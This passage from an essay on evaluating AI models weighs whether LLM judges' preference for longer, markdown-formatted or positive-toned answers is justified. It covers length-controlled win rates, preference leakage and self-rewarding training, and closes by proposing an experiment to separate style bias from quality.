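All these controls assume that presentation should not count. Dubois and colleagues call the comparison at equal length a simplifying assumption. If one assistant's instructions for replacing a tap include shutting off the water and another's leave it out, the first answer is longer because it is better. If this happens often, the regression may attribute some of the better assistant's wins to length and understate its quality.

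Some evidence suggests that judges' preference for longer answers is justified. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores. Adding length to the regression also barely changed the estimates of self-preference. The judges therefore valued length about as much as trained annotators did, though the annotators may themselves have overrated long answers.

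Soumik's tests separate useful length from padding more directly. When a program cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, the five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. The Gemini and Llama judges also favored padding, so their preference for longer answers was partly unwarranted. Claude and GPT-4o favored complete answers but not padded ones.

Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists plausibly help readers follow a calculation but do little for a story. Each of these figures rests on only 20 judgements, but they suggest that some of the measured style bias is a reasonable preference for answers that are easier to use.

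Tone raises the same difficulty. Arena acknowledges on its current website that its analysis of sentiment is observational and that answers with a positive tone may also be better answers. An experiment that changed only the tone would provide stronger evidence than a regression on users' votes.

Correcting for length can also give an assistant undeserved credit. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, appropriate for a nearly useless assistant. A simple length correction attributed the losses to brevity and raised the rate to 25.9%. The published version of the correction limits how much the regression can attribute to length, which lowered the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

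For these reasons it makes sense to publish raw and controlled scores together. A large difference between them shows that a model's rank depends on its presentation, and people can then check whether the extra length or structure is useful.

### Self-aligned assistants

None of these studies directly measures how much style inflates the score of a self-aligned model. The imitation models and the students in the leakage experiments were trained by distillation. Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied finished commercial and open models without varying their training data.

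In the experiment closest to self-rewarding training, teachers only chose between answers, and the leakage score was 5.2%. Self-rewarding models repeat that step over several rounds and also write the answers, so the effect could grow. But the GPT-4 models that judged Humpback and the self-rewarding Llama 2 had not written either assistant's training answers, so preference leakage in the strict sense should be limited. A general preference for long, orderly answers would still affect the scores.

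Length is the more obvious explanation for the self-rewarding model's gain. The model's win rate rose by just over ten points as its answers grew longer, and Claude 2.1's rose by almost nine on AlpacaEval when researchers only asked it for more detail. Length could therefore account for a good part of the gain, but the two models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A direct test would train two assistants from the same base model on the same instructions, one with human-written answers and one with the model's own. LLM judges, some related to the base model and some not, would then score both assistants, as would people with time to check the facts. Style would be inflating the judges' scores if they gave the self-trained assistant a larger advantage than the fact-checkers did, and if that difference shrank when an editor gave both sets of answers the same style.
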